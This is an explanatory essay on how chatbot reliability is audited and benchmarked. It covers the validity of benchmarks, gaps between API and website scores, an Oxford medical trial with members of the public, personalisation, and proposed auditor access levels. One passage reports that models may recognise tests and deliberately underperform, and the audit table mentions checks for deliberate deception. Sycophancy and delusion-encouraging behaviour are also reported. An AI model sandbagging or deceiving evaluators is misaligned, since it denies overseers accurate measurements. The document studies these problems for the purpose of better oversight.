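Nearly every auditor has a reason to want a striking result. Broadcasters compete with chatbots, Saturn sells an alternative, and charities need public attention. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, once ran news partnerships at Meta and says she wants to hold AI companies to account. AI companies have the opposite interest and much more money. It is therefore more important that others can check the results, though these interests don't make them wrong.

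Auditors vary a lot in how much of their work others can check. Suzgun and colleagues released their code, questions and results. Full Fact published its questions and reference answers, and ISD offers its full data to researchers who ask. IFPG's October summary gave the main percentages and promised a full methodology after the election, so voters could not use the methodology to judge the figures before voting.

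Human marking is the main expense in an audit. At ten minutes an answer, marking the broadcasters' 2,709 core answers once would take about 450 hours, and a second reviewer would double that. The multiple-choice news test avoided this work because a program could mark all 12,600 answers. Saving money can therefore affect what an audit measures, since the questions that are cheapest to mark are the least like ordinary conversation. One compromise is to have a judge model mark the answers and use a human-marked sample to correct its error count.

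Cost also limits the use of follow-up questions in audits. ISD's audit and the multiple-choice news test covered only single replies, with no earlier conversation. A real voter might write back that she has moved since she registered, which could make a correct general answer wrong for her.

### How quickly the results age

The chatbot answers in the broadcasters' report were more than four months old when it was published in October 2025. The products have changed several times since, so the 45% figure describes versions that are no longer available. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's first audit, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of this one. But the broadcasters say they used the free versions "this time", so the two audits may not have tested the same level of service.

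Older election audits are even less useful as a guide to current products. Fortune (2024) described a workshop where participants judged more than half of five models' answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. When someone asked where to vote in part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that there was no voting precinct with that postal code. Mistakes of this kind are still worth checking for in later tests, but the percentages are only of historical interest.

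An audit can even become outdated because it prompts a company to fix the faults it reports. This helps users, but the fix may cover only the published questions. A chatbot that now gives the right deadline for Arizona might still be wrong about the next state to change its law. A later audit should therefore include both old questions and new ones on the same subject, and report the error rate for each set separately.

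The correct answers change too. Arizona's five-calendar-day limit applies only up to the 2026 elections, so a reference answer that was right in June 2026 could lead graders to mark a correct answer wrong in 2028. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring instead of occasional studies. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. It can track changes in the products if it keeps its 22 questions and rechecks every reference answer before each round.

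## Whether test scores predict reliability in ordinary use

Benchmark scores are much cheaper to produce than audits and usually appear the day a model comes out, so people often treat them as forecasts of how reliable a chatbot will be. These forecasts are good only if the benchmark measures the right thing and the result holds in the setting where people use the chatbot.

### Construct validity and ecological validity

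A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to judge whether answers to a questionnaire reflect it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the idea to language models. Users mainly care whether a model can do the mathematics in their tax return, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

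Suppose a chatbot gets 92% on a multiple-choice exam in housing law, and its maker advertises that it understands tenants' rights. The chatbot may have got some answers right by ruling out implausible options or by remembering leaked questions. The exam may also not test some skills a tenant would expect from that claim, such as noticing that a landlord's letter isn't a valid eviction notice.

Ecological validity is the extent to which a test result holds under the conditions in which people use the system. The housing exam could measure legal knowledge perfectly and still be a poor guide to the advice a tenant gets. She might forget to mention that she lives in Scotland, and the website might give her a faster, weaker model than the one tested. Wang and colleagues distinguish between the content of the prompts, the task, and the context in which the system runs. Many benchmarks now use realistic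 prompts and tasks, but researchers have paid less attention to context.

### What 445 benchmarks measured

For their review of benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

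| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks deliberately to cover a defined range | 55.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
| Used whatever tasks were easily available, at least in part | 39.3% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
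| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas that experts define differently, such as harmlessness. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark developers. They should define the ability they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, and choose tasks that represent the whole range of that ability. They should explain the weaknesses of any questions they reuse and prepare for contamination. When reporting results, they should use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the intended ability.

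Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The benchmark has a well-defined scope and uses newly written questions. But a model can fail a problem because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic mistake, even if its reasoning is sound. They suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the marking program would then calculate. Models would no longer need to do the arithmetic, but they could still fail by misreading the text.

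The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa-type score of 0.52). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including many that appear in their announcements. A benchmark could follow all eight recommendations and still predict everyday reliability poorly, so studies that compare scores in two settings provide better evidence.

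### The same prompts through the API and the product

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven systems through the API and the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Six of the benchmarks covered school mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. The study used the 858 most informative of their 28,659 questions. The other three benchmarks tested social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy. The sycophancy test used pairs of stories about a dispute, with one story in each pair rewritten so that the person asking was in the wrong. A model failed if it sided with the person asking in both versions.

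The researchers kept the two routes, the API and the website, as similar as they could. All accounts with a given company had the same subscription, and all prompts came from the same network. The team switched off memory and personalisation and opened a new chat for each question. They also turned off search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no such switch, so on both routes they told it not to search. They sent each prompt to the API and the website within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. A program stripped out the formatting and marked both sets of answers in the same way. The team ran everything five times.

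Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the websites, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 5.6. Answers were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites.

| System | Accuracy lost on the website | Repeat agreement, API | Repeat agreement, website |
|---|---|---|---|
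| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 96.8% | 95.2% |

A change of a few points in accuracy can mean a large change in the error rate. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.0%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 1.3% to 3.0%.

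The averages also hide large differences between tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API but only 44.2% on the website. GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 94.0% to 75.0% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to. On school science questions, the average loss was 0.3 points. GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in ChatGPT than through the API on social bias and on one of the common-sense tests. Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score therefore wouldn't give a dependable estimate for the product.

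The systems' rankings also differed between the API and the website. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52, but it ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on specialist knowledge. On GSM8K, all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, so a few questions could reorder them. On specialist knowledge, they ranged from 14% to 63%. The 0.52 average therefore partly reflects scores that were too close to rank reliably in either setting.

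The paper also compares the loss on the website with downgrading to an older model, which is misleading because GPT 5.4 Instant scored lower than the older GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks. The two models differed by 4.5 points on average, ignoring which scored higher, slightly less than GPT 5.4 Thinking's gap between API and website. That gap is still large enough to matter when choosing between models.

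### Trying to reproduce the product

If researchers could make the API behave like the product, they could keep using the cheaper test. Wang and colleagues first gave the API versions of the companies' hidden instructions that had circulated online. This made its answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but it didn't close the accuracy gap, and in one case it widened the gap considerably. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, through the plain API and 91.3% in ChatGPT. With the circulated instructions, its API score fell to 63.0%. The instructions may have been incomplete or out of date.

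Changing the API's randomness setting made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight trials. Giving the models more or less time to reason made a significant difference in only one of eight, where accuracy changed by about two points.

The cause of the gap is unknown, partly because the chat products and the API may not run the same models. The researchers could only match each product to the API model with the closest name and description. If ChatGPT uses a differently tuned version of GPT 5.4, some of the gap comes from the model itself. Users of the chat products get less accurate answers whatever the cause, but researchers need to know the cause before they can correct API scores for the gap.

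The experiment also tested the chatbot websites with memory and search turned off, which isn't how most people use them. With search on, a chatbot might well beat the plain API on factual questions. The experiment shows that API scores don't transfer reliably to the website even when the website is made as similar to the API as possible, but it didn't measure how large the difference is for people who leave memory and search on.

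### When members of the public use the model

Even an API score that matched the product exactly might not account for the person asking the questions. Andrew Bean, who led the review of benchmarks, also led an Oxford trial of this problem, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of everyday medical cases, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named any conditions that had influenced the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

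The researchers randomly assigned people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

When the models received the full description directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

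The conversation records show where the correct information was lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full description | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | about 69% |
| Participant gives a final answer | less than 34.5% |

The first drop seems to have come largely from what people left out. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants began with incomplete information, and only seven of those 16 supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

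The second drop came after the model had suggested a relevant condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants had trouble picking out the right ones. The scoring may exaggerate this drop. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so someone who listed every suggestion would have done much better than someone who chose one. The results for course of action don't have this problem, and they show a smaller drop.

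Neither of two common substitutes for human testing predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they struggled with different cases than people did. They were also far too consistent, choosing the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case.

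The trial ran between August and October 2024, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. Newer models may ask about missing symptoms and state the most important advice more clearly, which would reduce both losses. A higher exam score wouldn't show that they do, because the older models already had the medical knowledge for most of these cases. The participants also weren't ill. A person with real chest pain might describe it more fully than someone reading about it, or might be too frightened to follow a long reply. The trial is good evidence that researchers need to test people and chatbots together, but they would need a new trial to measure how much today's products help.

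### A moving target

Even a test with real users on the real product applies only to the version they used. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) tried to repeat an earlier result on medical exam questions. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on 500 questions, compared with 94.2% in the original report. The researchers used the same selection procedure and found a similar gap on a second set of questions. They attribute the gap to changes in the model during the four months between the tests, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the model to confirm it.

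*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 encouraged delusions and conspiracy theories in 56 long conversations. Behaviour differed greatly between the API and the ChatGPT product, and the pattern had reversed when the researchers retested the same API endpoint two months later. Fifty-six conversations are too few to measure either difference precisely, but the reversal is a good reason to put a date on any safety result.

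Memory and personalisation can give two people different versions of a product on the same day. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 Americans paste 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the API included Tesla 93% of the time, but people's own chatbots included it only 35% of the time. Variety is harmless in recommendations and may be the purpose of personalisation. But on a medical exam question, people's chatbots between them gave all four possible answers, only one of which was correct.

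The researchers chose exam questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. It also can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of other parts of the product. To isolate the effect of a user's history, they added other people's old conversations to API prompts. For 23% of 514 exam questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten ordinary attempts. The models are old, but testers can still use the method by giving a chatbot several different histories and reporting the range of scores.

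Search is another source of change, because the same question may bring up different pages on another day or in another country. Testers can repeat their test if they turn search off, but then they measure a product that few people use. Leaving search on gives a more realistic result, but nobody can reproduce it exactly unless the testers save the pages the chatbot found.

Keeping up with these changes is harder because companies' terms of service may forbid programs that operate their websites automatically, even for research. Wang and colleagues used such a program but limited it to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, asking the original 28,659 benchmark questions once would take about 24 days.

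Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect more capable models to be more likely to underperform deliberately, and want auditors to look for this. For everyday factual questions, unnoticed differences between the test and the product are probably a more common problem.

### What benchmark scores can predict

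Benchmarks are still useful. Testers can give 20 models the same questions in an afternoon, and another team can repeat the test and look for mistakes. Testers can't run a trial with 1,298 people for every update. Controlled tests are also the only practical way to find out what caused a change, because testers can alter one setting and keep the rest the same.

A system that scores much higher than another through the API tends to stay ahead in the product. The scores published by Wang and colleagues include 55 cases in which two systems were more than five points apart on a benchmark through the API. The better system stayed ahead on the website in 46 of them (84%), compared with about two thirds of the closer pairs. On specialist knowledge, the better system stayed ahead in every case where it led by more than ten points through the API.

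Sycophancy was an exception. Gemini 3 Flash Fast led GPT 5.3 Instant by 18 points through the API but trailed it by four on the websites. Hidden instructions can directly change how agreeable a chatbot is, but they can't add much to what it knows. A large API lead in knowledge is therefore more likely to hold in the product than a large lead in behaviour.

Combining benchmarks also helps. Averaging the nine sets of scores puts Gemini 3 Flash Thinking first and Claude Haiku 4.5 last on both routes, and the only changes in between are swaps between adjacent models. This supports Kearns's argument that many imperfect benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If every benchmark uses complete, clearly written questions, adding more won't show what happens when a frightened patient leaves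 out a symptom.

Benchmark scores predict which of two systems will do better more accurately than they predict how often either will be wrong. A buyer could reasonably use them to reject a model that trails by 30 points on a test of relevant knowledge. To choose between the remaining two or three, she would need to test the products themselves on her own tasks, preferably with the people who will use them.

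### Access for auditors

Outsiders can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the model, the hidden instructions, the search results or the user's history unless the company lets them see or change those parts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or artificial ones that are statistically similar. Artificial profiles would carry less risk to privacy, but researchers would have to trust the company's claim that they closely resembled real ones.

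Brundage and colleagues propose much deeper access. They describe four levels of audit, each of which relies less on the company's word:

| Level | What auditors would get | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of API access to several versions, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with samples of internal records, staff interviews and checks that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
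| 3, high | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They consider level 1 achievable now and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels need technology and organisations that don't yet exist. Even level 2 would remove one of the main uncertainties in comparing APIs with websites, because auditors could confirm which model the product used.

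Companies would have to reveal trade secrets and security details, so auditors might work on company premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. The proposal also recommends legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. Auditors' fees shouldn't depend on their findings, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may still be lenient. The proposal therefore calls for ways of paying for audits that don't depend on the company being audited. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing.

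The proposal is about safety and security, not everyday accuracy. It covers errors that could cause serious harm but excludes an invented citation in a book on machine learning as too minor. A company could pass such an audit even if its chatbot often gave the wrong train times. Measuring ordinary errors would require the same access, plus a representative sample of what people ask.

The most useful idea for chatbots may be that audit results should expire. Under the proposal, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. Automated checks would detect changes to those conditions, and a significant change would suspend or downgrade the finding until auditors reviewed it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. If every small edit to the hidden instructions triggered a new audit, the work would never end, but in the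 experiment with GPT 5.3 Instant, instructions alone lowered a score by 25 points.
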